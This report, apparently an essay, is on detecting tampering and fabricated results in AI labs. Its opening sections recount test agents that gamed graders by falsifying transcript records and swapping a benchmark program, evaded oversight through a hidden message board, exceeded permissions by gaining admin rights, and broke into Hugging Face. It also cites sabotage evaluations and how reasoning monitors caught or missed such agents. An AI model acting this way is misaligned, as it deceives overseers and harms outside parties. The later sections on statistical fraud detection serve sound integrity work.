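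The incident was mainly a security failure, but it also involved insider tampering. The agents had legitimate access to an internal server that supplied them with software. They used it as a message board, gained administrator rights and created new accounts. An agent also replaced the server's stored copy of a trusted benchmark program with a version that agents controlled. If the test had loaded this version, the agent could have passed without solving the task. OpenAI found no evidence that any job had used the replacement. Checking the program against a stored hash of the original would have exposed the swap.

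OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that agents also tried to falsify the records of their own work. Most already had the right answer through cheating, but they believed an automated grader would check how they had obtained it, so they looked for ways to make the record show a legitimate solution. The grader did not check this, and they gained nothing from the effort.

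OpenAI missed several chances to stop them:

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent posts the first message on the server |
| Late May | An internal team sees an agent using the message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission |
| 27 June | A security alert leads staff to the agents' activity, but they decide not to stop the test |
| 5 July | After an outage, staff find an unauthorised account and take the server offline |
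| 7–8 July | Testing resumes, and agents get back onto the internet and build a new message board |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack without knowing who was behind it |
| 19–20 July | Another alert leads OpenAI to connect the attack to its own agents |

Staff thus had the first alert 23 days before they understood what was happening. *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (Sabin, 2026) quotes OpenAI's admission that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". The leaders handling the outage on 5 July did not know the significance of the message board, even though another team had seen an agent using it in May. OpenAI had the evidence but had not given it to the people who could stop the test, so better detection would not have fixed the problem.

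Records from OpenAI and Hugging Face established the connection. OpenAI found Hugging Face passwords and keys among files that the agents had stored with an outside service. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of these credentials after its own investigation, which had also found the address of OpenAI's server. This is strong evidence because the companies collected their records independently.

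### Reconstructing what the agents did

OpenAI asked two staff members of METR and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, to study the agents' behaviour. According to Fortune (2026), their assignment focused on 7 to 13 July, so it left out most of the early warnings. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) drew on about 1.2 million message-board entries and 1,300 transcripts of individual agents' actions and reasoning. They estimate that about 1,200 agents used the board and about 700 took part in the attack.

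To see how complete the transcripts were, the investigators picked 100 messages at random and searched for the action that had produced each one. They concluded that the agents in their sample accounted for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. Because many transcripts had small gaps, the records covered only a little over 90% of it. The investigators also had to reconstruct when each action happened, because the transcripts didn't record it.

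In at least 96 transcripts, about 7%, an agent made it look as if it had run one command when it had run another. The investigators found only small, obvious tests of the technique. A careful agent would have left something much harder to spot, so 7% is a minimum. Agents also tried to delete earlier transcript entries, but the investigators found no case where this worked.

OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors ultimately see, but Wijk and colleagues found altered outputs in the transcripts that OpenAI gave them. The two statements are hard to reconcile unless the graders and monitors use a different record from those transcripts. A laboratory in this position should find out, before an incident, which of its logs an agent can influence.

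The agents' written reasoning recorded their intent at the time of the act, a kind of evidence that investigators of human misconduct almost never get. Agents openly discussed fabricating a clean record for the grader. In the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues examined, their stated aim was always to fool the automated grader, never a person. This evidence is much more direct than Lu's search history, but it will be available only if agents keep writing down their intentions where people can read them.

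The investigators could not read all this material in their six days at OpenAI, so they relied heavily on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. These agents made errors that the investigators did not catch for some time, and they often adopted the viewpoint of the agent they were examining. Wijk and colleagues saw no sign that the agents had lied, but could not rule it out. I think a laboratory should use a different developer's model for this work where it can, since a model may be too lenient with copies of itself.

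OpenAI already had software that monitors agents' reasoning, but was not running it on these tests. The company says the current version would have alerted staff more than a day before the attack on Hugging Face. That seems plausible, given how openly the agents discussed their plans. But OpenAI had improved its monitors using what it learned from the incident, so this is a test on a case they were tuned to catch. OpenAI did not give a false-positive rate with this claim.

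### How often agents sabotage work in tests

Researchers have also tried to measure how readily models commit sabotage when they get the chance. In *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research*, Kirk, Souly and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, gave four Claude models simulated research work inside an AI company. They found no case of a model starting sabotage unprompted.

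They then placed the models partway through work in which earlier actions had already begun to undermine the research. Claude Mythos Preview actively continued the sabotage in 7% of cases, Sonnet 4.6 in 4%, Opus 4.6 in 3% and Opus 4.7 Preview in none. In most of the cases where Mythos Preview continued, its reasoning did not match what it told the user, so someone who read only its reports could have missed the sabotage.

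Google DeepMind's researchers found a similar rate in a different kind of test, which put Gemini models in 17 simulated workplaces that gave them an incentive to sabotage (Lindner, Krakovna and Farquhar, 2026, *Gram*). The models misbehaved in about 2–3% of runs, often because they were overeager to reach a goal or play a role. When the researchers made the simulations more realistic and removed nudges towards bad behaviour, the rate usually fell close to zero.

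None of these figures measures the rate of sabotage in real laboratories. The 7% applies only to work that somebody had already begun to sabotage, and the 2–3% to situations designed to tempt the model. The zeros are also uncertain, because a model that behaves well in all 300 test runs could still have a true sabotage rate of nearly 1% at the usual 95% confidence level, or up to 10,000 cases in a million tasks. A model may also behave better because it recognises that it is being tested. Kirk and colleagues name this as a limitation, and they found that Opus 4.7 Preview, the model with the best result, was notably likely to suspect a test.

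The OpenAI incident suggests that evaluating one agent at a time could badly underestimate what a large group will do, because the agents were influencing one another. Wijk and colleagues found that more than 90% of the 533 agents active on the message board during the main attack quickly joined in. Most of these agents were trying to pass a test, not spoil anyone's research, so an evaluation that looks only for attempts to harm research might not count what they did.

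### Why nobody knows the base rate

To calculate a base rate, we would need the number of tampering cases and the number of pieces of work they were hidden among. AI companies publish neither. The known cases are weak evidence of the total, because we don't know what share of cases becomes public. Five known cases would mean ten in total if half become public, but 500 if only one in a hundred does.

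The public probably learns of only a small share of the tampering that stays inside a company. ByteDance made its public statement after rumours spread online, and xAI explained its prompt changes after users saw the effects. Independent testers exposed the problems with Reflection 70B and Llama 4. OpenAI announced its agents' role in the attack five days after Hugging Face reported a break-in. According to Sabin, Anthropic and Meta then disclosed that their own models had hacked real systems during testing, so similar incidents had happened without the public knowing. Outsiders would see no sign of a slightly weakened training run or a false number in an internal report.

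The count also depends on what we treat as one case. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, and the incident there could count as one case, as 1,200 agents that used a forbidden message board, or as 96 transcripts with false entries. The number of employees might be a sensible denominator for people, but an agent can run as thousands of copies and complete more tasks in a week than an engineer does in a career. A company could estimate its rate of tampering by thoroughly investigating a random sample of finished work. If tampering affected one project in a thousand, the company would have to investigate about 3,000 projects to have a 95% chance of including at least one case, and it would still miss any tampering that its investigators failed to recognise.

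## Statistical tests for fabricated data and how often they succeed

Researchers can measure how well a test for fabricated data works, without knowing how common fabrication is, by mixing invented data with genuine data and counting how often the test is right, but few have done so. Most of these tests come from investigations of data that somebody already suspected. Crone and Green (2025) warn in *Tools of the data detective* that such tests may therefore not generalise, so a test that helped to expose one fabricator may miss the next.

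### Averages that cannot exist

The simplest test is GRIM, short for granularity-related inconsistency of means. Suppose 20 people answer a question with a whole number from 1 to 7, and a paper reports an average of 3.16. The answers must add up to a whole number. A total of 63 gives an average of 3.15 and a total of 64 gives 3.20, so no set of 20 answers averages 3.16. To test any such average, a checker multiplies it by the number of people, rounds to the nearest whole number and divides by the number of people again. If the result, rounded to the same number of decimal places, differs from the reported average, the reported numbers cannot all be right.

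GRIM works best on small groups. With 20 people, an average can have only 20 of the 100 possible two-digit decimal endings, so a randomly invented average would fail four times in five. With 90 people it would fail one time in ten, and with 100 or more it could never fail. Averaging several questions per person weakens the test in the same way, since 20 people who answer five questions each give 100 answers.

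*The GRIM Test* (Brown and Heathers, 2017) applied the method to 260 recent psychology articles, of which 71 had suitable data. Of those 71, 36 reported at least one impossible average, and 16 of the 36 reported several. Brown and Heathers asked for the data behind 21 of the articles and received nine sets. All nine confirmed that the article contained a reporting error, and three articles needed extensive corrections.

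GRIM is therefore very good at finding errors, but failing it is only weak evidence of fabrication. Half of these psychologists surely did not invent their data. Many impossible averages have ordinary causes, such as a typing error or a few people skipping the question. *Assumptions, Borderline Cases, and Misapplications of the GRIM Test in Forensic Metascience* (2026) stresses that the test is valid only for whole-number data from a known number of people. Rounding can also mislead a careless checker. If 16 people's answers add up to 50, the average is 3.125, which some programs round to 3.13 and others to 3.12.

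*Artificial intelligence to enhance research integrity in evidence-based medicine* (2026) describes a related method, SPRITE, which reconstructs plausible datasets from summary statistics. The software starts with any list of answers that has the reported length and average. It then repeatedly raises one answer and lowers another by the same amount, keeping the average the same, until the standard deviation (a measure of how spread out the answers are) also matches the reported one. Repeating this from different starting lists produces a collection of datasets that could have produced the published numbers.

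If 20 people rate something from 1 to 5 and the reported average is 4.50, the standard deviation can't be more than 1.28. A reported standard deviation of 1.50 is therefore impossible, and 1.28 is possible only if the answers were seventeen 5s, one 3 and two 1s. An investigator then has to judge whether real people would have answered that way, which depends on the question.

### Digits that people favour or avoid

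Tests on digits rest on the idea that people are bad at imitating chance. When measurements have enough digits, the last one is close to random, so each digit from 0 to 9 should end about a tenth of the numbers. Someone inventing numbers may favour some endings and avoid others. An analyst counts how often each digit occurs and adds up the following quantity over all ten digits:

(observed count − expected count)² ÷ expected count

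Last-digit tests need a lot of numbers to detect fabrication. A chi-squared test compares the count of each final digit with the equal counts expected in honest data, where the test statistic exceeds 16.9 only 5% of the time. Suppose somebody invents 100 numbers and avoids endings that look too round, so that 0 and 5 occur twice each and the other eight digits 12 times each. The statistic is 16, just below the usual limit, even though the habit is strong. With 200 numbers in the same proportions, the statistic is 32, which chance would almost never produce.

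In many collections of numbers that vary widely in size, such as the populations of towns, first digits follow Benford's law. The share of numbers that begin with the digit d is log₁₀(1 + 1/d), so about 30% begin with 1 and fewer than 5% with 9. Accountants and investigators look for departures from this pattern to find financial fraud. Crone and Green think this test has little use in psychology, because it needs at least 250 numbers, which should ideally range from 1 to 100,000 with little rounding and no cut-off.

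### Results that vary too little

People who invent data also tend to underestimate how much real results differ by chance. Even the standard deviation varies from group to group. If its true value is σ and each group has n people, the measured value is typically off by about σ ÷ √(2n).

*Contributions towards understanding and building sustainable science* (Hartgerink, 2020) gives the example of a study by Dirk Smeesters, a psychologist who resigned from Erasmus University. Three groups of 15 people had standard deviations of 25.09, 24.58 and 25.65. With groups that small, each of these figures has a standard error of about 4.6, yet the standard deviation of the three figures was only about 0.5. When Simonsohn simulated the study 100,000 times with honest random data, the three figures were this close together in only 1.21% of the simulations. That is a good reason to ask Smeesters for his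 data, but it would be a poor reason to accuse someone found by screening many studies, since the same check would flag about 12 of every 1,000 honest ones.

The averages of different groups can also be too alike. In a trial that assigns patients to treatments at random, the groups should differ slightly in age, weight and so on before treatment starts. Each difference has a p-value, the chance of a difference at least that large if only luck is at work, and in an honest trial these p-values should spread evenly between 0 and 1. If most are close to 1, the groups match too well. One way to combine them is to calculate

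−2 × [ln(1 − p₁) + ln(1 − p₂) + …]

which should come to about 20 for ten comparisons. In an example that uses a slight variant of this formula, Hartgerink got 18 for ten honest simulated comparisons and 118 for ten in which he had made the groups too similar.

John Carlisle, a British anaesthetist, used similar reasoning to help expose Yoshitaka Fujii, who had invented data in many trials. Carlisle later applied the method to 5,087 trials. *Artificial intelligence to enhance research integrity in evidence-based medicine* reports that, with a strict threshold, the method flagged about 1.6% of the unretracted trials. Nobody knows how many of those flags were correct. Raw data seem to reveal much more. When editors of the journal *Anaesthesia* examined individual patients' data from 153 submitted trials, they judged that 44% contained false data. The two percentages are not directly comparable,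 because they come from different sets of trials and the 44% rests on the editors' judgement.

### Relations between variables

Real measurements are related in ways that a fabricator may not know about or be able to imitate. In reaction-time experiments, for example, slower people tend to be less consistent. An analyst can measure this correlation in many genuine studies and check whether the suspect study falls far outside the usual range. The same approach works for the size of the main effect, because fabricators often exaggerate the result they want. Both comparisons need genuine data on the same question, and published studies are a poor source because journals prefer large effects, which makes honest effects look bigger than they are.

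### Data invented by psychologists

Hartgerink and three colleagues tested most of these methods on data whose origin they knew. They left out GRIM and SPRITE, which did not suit their data.

Their first experiment concerned anchoring, the tendency of a number mentioned in a question to pull people's estimates towards it. The genuine data came from an international project that had repeated four anchoring studies in 36 laboratories. The team emailed 1,000 psychologists, mostly in the US, and asked them to invent averages and standard deviations for the same four studies. It offered $30 each, with another $50 for the three whose data was hardest to detect, and collected 39 sets. The psychologists knew that the team would run statistical tests but not which ones.

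The second experiment used raw data from the Stroop task, in which people name the colour a word is printed in, which may differ from the colour it spells out. Twenty-one genuine datasets came from a similar project. The 28 fabricated datasets came from researchers in the Netherlands and Belgium, who each invented response times for 25 people under two conditions. They received €100, and the three best could win €100 more.

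The table gives the AUROC for each kind of test, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect:

| Test | Anchoring averages (36 genuine, 39 invented) | Stroop raw data (21 genuine, 28 invented) |
|---|---|---|
| Groups too similar (p-values) | 0.50–0.52 | not tested |
| Too little variation, all groups pooled | 0.26–0.54 | not tested |
| Too little variation, like compared with like | 0.76–0.83 | 1.00 |
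| Effect too large | 0.73–0.76 | 0.98 |
| Relations between variables | not tested | 0.55–0.83 |
| First digits | not tested | 0.02–0.55 |
| Final digits | not tested | 0.38–0.51 |

The test that compares p-values did no better than guessing, although the same idea had helped in real cases. For one kind of result, at a threshold meant to flag 1% of honest data, it flagged 12 of the 39 invented sets but also 6 of the 36 genuine ones (17%), a false-positive rate far too high for practical use.

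The results on variation are more encouraging, but the better scores come from versions of the test that the team tried after seeing its original plan fail. The team had planned to pool all the groups in the anchoring studies. That method assumes that guesses about the height of Everest vary as much as guesses about the number of babies born each day, which is false, and one version of the pooled test flagged every dataset, genuine or not. The best of the later versions caught only 9 of the 39 invented datasets (23%), with no false alarms among the 36 genuine ones. With so few genuine datasets, the true false-positive rate could still be as high as about 8%.

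In the Stroop data, the variation test separated invented from genuine datasets perfectly, but only when they were compared with each other. By the usual statistical thresholds, all 49 datasets varied suspiciously little, including the 21 genuine ones, so an analyst with a single dataset could not have used the test to tell whether it was invented. I think the most useful finding in either experiment is that the theoretical model of genuine data was wrong and that comparison with actual genuine data corrected for it.

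Both digit tests failed. For average response times, the first-digit test almost always rated genuine data as more suspicious than invented data, with an AUROC of 0.02 to 0.04. Genuine response times do not follow Benford's law because they fall in a narrow range: nobody reacts in under 50 milliseconds, and few people take more than two seconds. The invented averages were more spread out and fit the law better. The final-digit test never flagged more than two of the 28 invented sets, and it also flagged two of the 21 genuine ones.

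Using a random number generator seemed to help fabricators evade detection in the anchoring experiment, where tests for exaggerated effects had an average AUROC of 0.60 against the 11 people who used one and 0.80 against the 28 who did not. It made no consistent difference in the Stroop experiment. Real fabricators would have more at stake than these participants, who received a gift card, and might take more care. Only 2 of the 80 Stroop specialists whom the team first approached took part, so most of the invented Stroop data probably came from people who knew the task less well.

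Hartgerink calculates that if 2% of datasets were fabricated, and a test caught all of them while wrongly flagging 5% of the rest, only 29% of the datasets it flagged would be fabricated. At the same 2% rate, the figure would be about 5% for the test that caught 9 of 39, if its false-positive rate really were 8%. The team's summary of the work, *Detection of data fabrication using statistical tools* (2019), argues against widespread or automatic use of these tests and recommends comparing suspect data with genuine data on the same topic.

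### Trial sites compared with one another

In large drug trials, dozens of hospitals follow the same protocol and record the same measurements, so statisticians can compare each site with the rest. This is called central statistical monitoring. A site where someone invents patients may report blood pressures that vary too little, visits on public holidays or too few side effects.

*Using statistical techniques to detect fraud* (O'Kelly, 2004) describes an early blind test. Three physicians invented depression scores for patients at three sites, and these were added to data from 18 genuine sites. A statistician who did not know how many sites were fake, or which ones, looked for unusual averages and correlations. The statistician found one of the three fake sites and wrongly named one genuine site.

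TransCelerate BioPharma, a drug industry group, ran a larger test with data from a trial on chronic lung disease that had 178 sites and 1,554 patients. Specialists in the disease planted invented data for 43 patients at seven sites. A team that included clinicians and statisticians examined vital signs, lung function, visit dates and side effects, then wrote rules for flagging sites. The rules flagged 45 sites, including six of the seven with invented data, so 39 were false alarms. In three other versions of the data, which simulated studies of different sizes, the rules flagged 28, 19 and 11 sites, including five, five and three of the seven.

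*Central statistical monitoring* (Pogue and colleagues, 2013) used a trial in which investigators had documented real fabrication at 9 of 109 centres. Pogue and colleagues built five risk scores from 52 possible warning signs, with AUROCs between 0.90 and 0.95. These figures are probably too high, because the warning signs were chosen and tested on the same nine centres. A second trial with no fabrication confirmed that false alarms were rare, but it could not show whether the scores would catch another fabricator.

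The most realistic evidence comes from the Second European Stroke Prevention Study, a trial of 7,040 patients at 60 centres that ran from 1989 to 1995. One fraudulent centre enrolled 438 patients, most of them real people who never received the trial's drugs. Decades later, statisticians who did not know what was wrong with the trial ran 838 tests on each centre and combined each centre's results into one score. Five centres crossed the threshold for suspicion, and the fraudulent centre ranked second. That centre had reported only serious side effects, and its patients' laboratory results varied unusually little.

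The centre that ranked first was honest. Its patients were older and had longer medical histories than those elsewhere, which explained all its odd results. The other three flagged centres had much lower scores, and about three honest centres would be expected to cross the threshold by chance alone.

| Trial | Fake sites flagged | Honest sites flagged | Share of flags that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
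| Depression | 1 of 3 | 1 of 18 | 50% |
| Chronic lung disease | 6 of 7 | 39 of 171 | 13% |
| Stroke | 1 of 1 | 4 of 59 | 20% |

A list on which 13% or 20% of the sites are fraudulent may be good enough for a trial's organisers, because they have to inspect some sites anyway and the list is much better than choosing at random. The statisticians also repeated their analysis on earlier portions of the stroke data. The fraudulent centre stood out from about a quarter of the final data onwards, when it had enrolled fewer than half its patients. But they worked with data that others had already cleaned, and data from a live trial would be messier.

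### Why digit tests worked on tumour data

One study seems to contradict the finding that digit tests are useless. In *Detecting fabrication in large-scale molecular omics data*, Bradshaw and Payne (2021) took measurements of how many copies of each of 17,156 genes were present in 100 tumour samples. They added 50 fake samples and reduced every sample to 20 numbers: how often each digit from 0 to 9 appeared in the first decimal place and in the second. Machine learning models then sorted real from fake with 82% to 100% accuracy, compared with 67% for calling every sample real.

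The amount of data may partly explain these results, but it can't be the whole explanation. Hartgerink's team ran each digit test on only 25 numbers, although Hartgerink gives a rule of thumb of at least 45 or 50. The experiment therefore shows that digit tests fail on small datasets of response times, but it is much weaker evidence about large ones. However, Bradshaw and Payne repeated one version of their test with fewer and fewer genes, and their two best models stayed above 95% accuracy until fewer than 20 genes were left.

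I think the bigger difference is that Bradshaw and Payne's models learned from labelled examples. Hartgerink's team compared digits with a theoretical pattern, which genuine response times did not follow. Bradshaw and Payne didn't need a theoretical pattern, because their models learned how the digits differed between 50 real and 25 fake samples. The models then classified new samples from the same two sources.

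The fakes also differed in that a computer made them, using one of three methods: drawing random values within each gene's range, shuffling real values between samples, or deleting parts of a real sample and having software fill the gaps. Neighbouring genes often have identical values in a real tumour, because a whole stretch of chromosome is copied or lost at once. Random drawing and shuffling destroy this pattern, which may well be why the digits changed. If so, the models were detecting broken relations between genes, and their results would be weak evidence about people's habits with numbers.

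Each model was also trained and tested on data faked by the same method, but a laboratory rarely has labelled fakes from the insider it is trying to catch. Bradshaw and Payne looked for retracted papers to test their method on, but found the data missing, incomplete or in unusable formats.

### Numbers invented by language models

Language models have made it easy to fabricate data, and several recent studies test whether such data can be detected. In *Exploring Detection Methods for Synthetic Medical Datasets Created With a Large Language Model*, Taloni, Coco and colleagues (2025) had OpenAI's GPT-4o invent 12 datasets for fictional eye studies. They ran 304 checks and found signs of fabrication in 103 (34%). Some signs were crude, such as patients whose names did not match their sex, or first visits at weekends. Others were statistical, including repetitive last digits and almost no correlation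 between variables that should be related.

They then gave the model detailed instructions for avoiding these mistakes. In 12 new datasets, only 14 of 304 checks (4.6%) found anything, and four datasets passed as authentic. Many statistical checks flag about 5% of genuine data by design, so genuine datasets may have produced a similar rate. The study did not include any, so it gives no false-positive rate. It does show that a known test loses value once a fabricator can use it to correct the fake data.

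Some fabricated data can be detected because it is too consistent. *The Novelty Horizon, H_N* (Kimuya, Mwadulo and Kinyua, 2026) compared measurements from a real electrical circuit with data from scripts that a language model had written. Separate instruments for voltage and current each make small errors, so real readings never fit together exactly. The mismatch was typically about 0.006 ohms in the experiment. In the generated data it was about 5 × 10⁻¹⁷ ohms, no more than a computer's rounding error, because the scripts had calculated some of the values from the others. A fabricator who knew about this check could add noise.

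The test most relevant to AI laboratories examines tables of results in language-processing papers. For *TAB-AUDIT*, Huang, Peng and Qu (2026) collected 1,012 papers written by people and had GPT-4o write 976 on similar topics with invented results. They separated each table's labels from its numbers and measured how well GPT-2, a much older language model, predicted each part. In the fakes, the labels looked ordinary but the numbers were unusual for those labels. The invented numbers also had more repeated values and more columns that rose or fell steadily than the real ones.

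Combining these signs gave an AUROC of 0.987. With a threshold that wrongly flagged about 5% of human papers, the detector caught 93% of the fakes. But when Huang and colleagues tried it on papers from a newer model, GPT-5.2, the AUROC fell to 0.883, and the detector caught only 22% of the fakes at the same false-positive rate. An AUROC of 0.883 can therefore mislead a laboratory that can tolerate few false alarms. If 1% of papers had results invented by the newer model, only about 4% of the papers flagged at that rate would be fakes.

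People do not seem to be much better. Three computer science doctoral students who looked at 50 of the tables achieved an AUROC of 0.66. *Raw Data as the Verification Layer* (2026) cites a blind survey in which 250 scientists tried to distinguish real microscope images from AI-generated ones and were right 40% to 51% of the time.

These detectors are also built for an easier problem than the one a laboratory faces. Huang and colleagues tested papers in which every result was invented, and they score a paper by its typical table, which they acknowledge can hide a single suspicious table in an otherwise normal paper. An insider who changes one number in a genuine table would leave almost nothing for the detector to find.

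Asking for the original data may work better than any of these tests. *Can I trust this paper?* (2025) reports that the journal editor Tsuyoshi Miyakawa requested raw data for 41 papers whose results looked suspiciously beautiful. Researchers withdrew 21 of the papers at once, and Miyakawa rejected another 19 because the data were insufficient or did not match the results. Some of these 40 teams may only have kept poor records, so the outcomes do not prove that they all fabricated data. An AI laboratory owns its employees' data, so it would not have to rely on their willingness to share it.

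### Which tests suit machine learning

Statistical tests on digits and variation could at best catch an insider who makes up results, for instance by running an experiment once and inventing the results of four repeats. They would not detect an insider who tampers with the training code, runs it and reports the score accurately. That score is a real measurement, so its digits are as random as they should be, and repeated runs vary by the usual amount.

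Some of these tests rely on assumptions that machine learning results don't meet. Benford's law needs numbers that span several orders of magnitude, but most benchmark scores are percentages, and competing models often score within a few points of one another. Final-digit tests need far more numbers than most results tables contain. GRIM's arithmetic works well for accuracy scores, because each score is usually a whole number of correct answers divided by the number of questions.

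The test for exaggerated effects worked well on the data that Hartgerink's psychologists fabricated, but it doesn't help when an insider wants to hide an effect, as the saboteur did in one of Shenoy and colleagues' experiments. When the psychologists invented results with no effect, the test that compares p-values could not distinguish those results from genuine ones.

The variation test can be applied to results from runs with different seeds. Suppose a table compares ten training methods and reports a standard deviation for each, based on five runs with different seeds. By the formula above, each standard deviation should be off by about a third of its true value (1 ÷ √10). If all ten agree to within a few percent, that is a reason to ask for the run logs. Standard deviations that vary more than expected would be harder to interpret, because some training methods really are less stable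 than others. Pooling groups that differed in this way ruined the planned test in the anchoring experiment.

Comparing similar runs, as statisticians compare trial sites, seems the most promising approach to me. Laboratories often train many small models with the same code and only one or two settings changed. Analysts could check whether the runs from one account or group of machines differ from the rest, or whether a model's benchmark scores are much worse than expected from its training loss. Unlike psychologists, a laboratory can also make its own genuine reference data by repeating small runs under supervision. It could plant some spoiled runs among them, as TransCelerate did with trial sites, to measure its own error rates, since those from drug trials would not apply.

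Honest runs will still cause many false alarms, because researchers change things on purpose to see what happens. An unusual run may be honest, like the centre with older patients. The comparison also works only if most of the runs are sound. The statisticians who reanalysed the stroke trial warn that their method may miss a problem that affects more than about 20% of the data overall. If an insider spoils three runs in a hundred, those runs might stand out, but altering a software library that all hundred use would shift them together, so none would stand out.

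## Checking whether reported evaluation scores are possible and true

GRIM, a test for impossible averages, can also detect accuracy scores that cannot occur on a benchmark with few questions. A possible score can still be false, so to verify it, someone must check the model's answers and then rerun the model.

### Scores that no set of answers can produce

Suppose a results table gives a model 71.5% on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 hard science questions. With 141 right answers the score is 71.2%, and with 142 it is 71.7%, so a single run on all 198 questions cannot score 71.5%. An average of four runs can, because 566 right answers out of 792 is 71.46%, which rounds to 71.5%. Another innocent explanation is that five questions failed to run and the team left them out, since 138 right out of 193 is also 71.5%. A checker therefore has to know how the team calculated a score before calling it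 impossible.

The check loses its force as the number of answers grows. There are 1,001 percentages with one decimal place, from 0.0 to 100.0, and a run of 198 questions can produce only 199 of them. An invented score would therefore fail about four times in five. With 1,000 questions, it could never fail:

| Answers behind the score | Possible scores, one decimal place | Possible scores, two decimal places |
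|---|---|---|
| 198 (one run) | 20% | 2% |
| 792 (four runs) | 79% | 8% |
| 1,000 | 100% | 10% |
| 10,000 | 100% | 100% |

Reporting scores to more decimal places makes impossible scores easier to detect, but an insider can pass this check by calculating the score from a false number of correct answers. For example, if a model answered 131 of 198 questions correctly, an insider could claim 142 by reporting 71.7%.

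It is harder to invent several scores that fit together. *Testing the Consistency of Performance Scores Reported for Binary Classification Problems* (Fazekas and Kovács, 2023) presents a check for classifiers that sort cases into two groups, such as scans with signs of disease (positive) and without (negative). Papers on these classifiers often report three or more scores, all calculated from the same four counts: the positive cases the classifier got right and wrong, and the negative cases it got right and wrong. Given the numbers of positive and negative cases in the test set, the two counts of right answers determine the other two, so a computer can try every possible pair and calculate the scores each would give. If no pair matches all the reported scores after rounding, the scores cannot have come from the experiment as described.

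Kovács and Fazekas (2023), in *mlscorecheck*, their free software for running these checks, use an example with 100 positive and 1,000 negative cases. The classifier recognises 81 of the positives and 850 of the negatives. Its accuracy is 931 ÷ 1,100, or 0.8464, and its recall (the share of positives it recognises) is 0.81. The authors also report the F1 score, which falls with both missed positives and false alarms. With 19 missed positives and 150 false alarms, it is

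F1 = 2 × 81 ÷ (2 × 81 + 150 + 19) = 0.4894

Now suppose somebody raises the reported accuracy slightly, to 0.8473. That accuracy is possible, because 932 correct answers would produce it. But a recall of 0.81 means that 81 of those answers were true positives and the other 851 were true negatives, which gives an F1 score of 0.4909, not the reported 0.4894.

Checking several scores together is useful even when the test set is too large for a check on accuracy alone. In another of Fazekas and Kovács's examples, with 7,000 cases and three scores given to four decimal places, only two of about six million possible pairs of counts fit the scores. Changing the accuracy by 0.001 leaves no pair that fits. The software goes through the values of one count and solves for the other instead of trying every pair, so it can handle millions of cases.

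Averaged scores are harder to check. Researchers with little data often use cross-validation, in which they divide the data into, say, five parts, test on each part in turn after training on the rest, and average the five scores. The combinations of counts quickly become too many to try. Fazekas and Kovács instead use integer programming, a standard technique for finding whole numbers that satisfy a set of conditions, but this works for only four of the 20 kinds of score they cover.

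### What the check found in medical research

Fazekas and Kovács describe the check as having no false positives because it relies on arithmetic, not probability. That is correct if a positive means only that the scores don't fit the experiment the checker specified. The check doesn't measure how often such a mismatch results from tampering. In the three medical fields they examined, where they found an explanation for a failed check, it was usually a flawed or undisclosed method.

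In the first field, researchers train software to trace blood vessels in photographs of the retina. Most of them test it on the same 20 images. Each photograph is a disc on a black background that makes up about 30% of the pixels. Background pixels are trivially easy to classify, so counting them raises the accuracy. Some teams counted them and others didn't, but few said which they had done. Across 100 papers, about 30% of the scores fitted neither method. The rest fitted only one, which showed which pixels those teams had counted. Researchers had therefore been ranking algorithms by scores that were not comparable.

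Researchers in the second field try to predict premature birth from electrical signals in the womb. Several teams reported nearly perfect results on a dataset of 38 positive and 262 negative records. One paper reported a recall of 0.9139, a specificity (the share of negatives recognised) of 0.9733 and an accuracy of 0.9447. With so few positives, that recall and specificity imply an accuracy of about 0.966, close to the specificity. Fazekas and Kovács tried all 918 ways of dividing the records into five parts, and none could produce the reported scores.

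The scores do fit a test set with 244 positives, the number the researchers had after generating artificial records. They probably generated these before splitting the data into training and test sets, so records closely related to the test records ended up in the training set and made the test far too easy. An earlier team had to rebuild the methods of 11 papers to find this flaw.

For the third field, skin lesion classification, Fazekas and Kovács picked the ten most cited papers from a survey. Seven gave enough detail to check. Two passed, three had a few inconsistent results that may be typing errors, and two had more serious problems. One of the last two used an unusual weighting that explained its numbers. Fazekas and Kovács tried several explanations for the other, and none worked.

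An AI laboratory could use the check on its own classifiers, such as filters for dangerous requests. The check takes almost no effort, and a failure is a good reason to ask how somebody calculated the score. A pass is very weak evidence of honesty, because anyone can run the same software on invented scores before reporting them.

### Sampling error and the best of many versions

A score that somebody measured and reported honestly can still be misleading, because it depends partly on luck. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) treats a benchmark's questions as a random draw from a much larger pool. Another draw would have given a somewhat different score. If a model answers a share s of n questions correctly, the standard error, which is the typical size of this difference, is

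√(s × (1 − s) ÷ n)

For 141 right answers out of 198, the standard error is 3.2 percentage points, so the usual 95% range extends about six points either way. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) warns against the usual error bars when a test has fewer than a few hundred questions. For example, a model that gets 20 out of 20 right would have a standard error of zero, which wrongly implies that it would be certain to answer a 21st question correctly.

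Sampling error can help an insider hide an inflated score. If someone adds five points to a score on 198 questions, a colleague who tests the model on 198 different questions may well attribute the gap to chance.

A developer who tests many versions of a model and reports only the best also benefits from luck. If 27 versions are equally good and their errors are independent, the highest score will on average be about two standard errors too high. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, counted 27 versions that Meta tested privately on the voting website LMArena shortly before it released Llama 4. The researchers also submitted two identical copies of another model under different names. One scored 1,069 points and the other 1,052, with four other models ranked between them.

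LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* objects that the error ranges of the two scores overlap. They do, at roughly 20 points either way, so chance alone could produce a 17-point gap. But that supports Singh and colleagues' argument, since chance was enough to move a model past four competitors. Error ranges of this size imply a standard error of about 10 points, which would make the highest-scoring of 27 identical versions look about 20 points better than it is.

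The two sides disagree much more about the size of the effect in practice. Singh and colleagues simulated it, but they report a gain of about 100 points for ten versions in one part of their paper and about 50 points for 20 versions in another. LMArena replies that the result depends on how much the simulated versions differ, which the researchers chose arbitrarily. It estimates a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, shrinking to zero as new votes come in. Neither side is neutral, since LMArena runs the leaderboard and several of the researchers work at Cohere, which competes on it.

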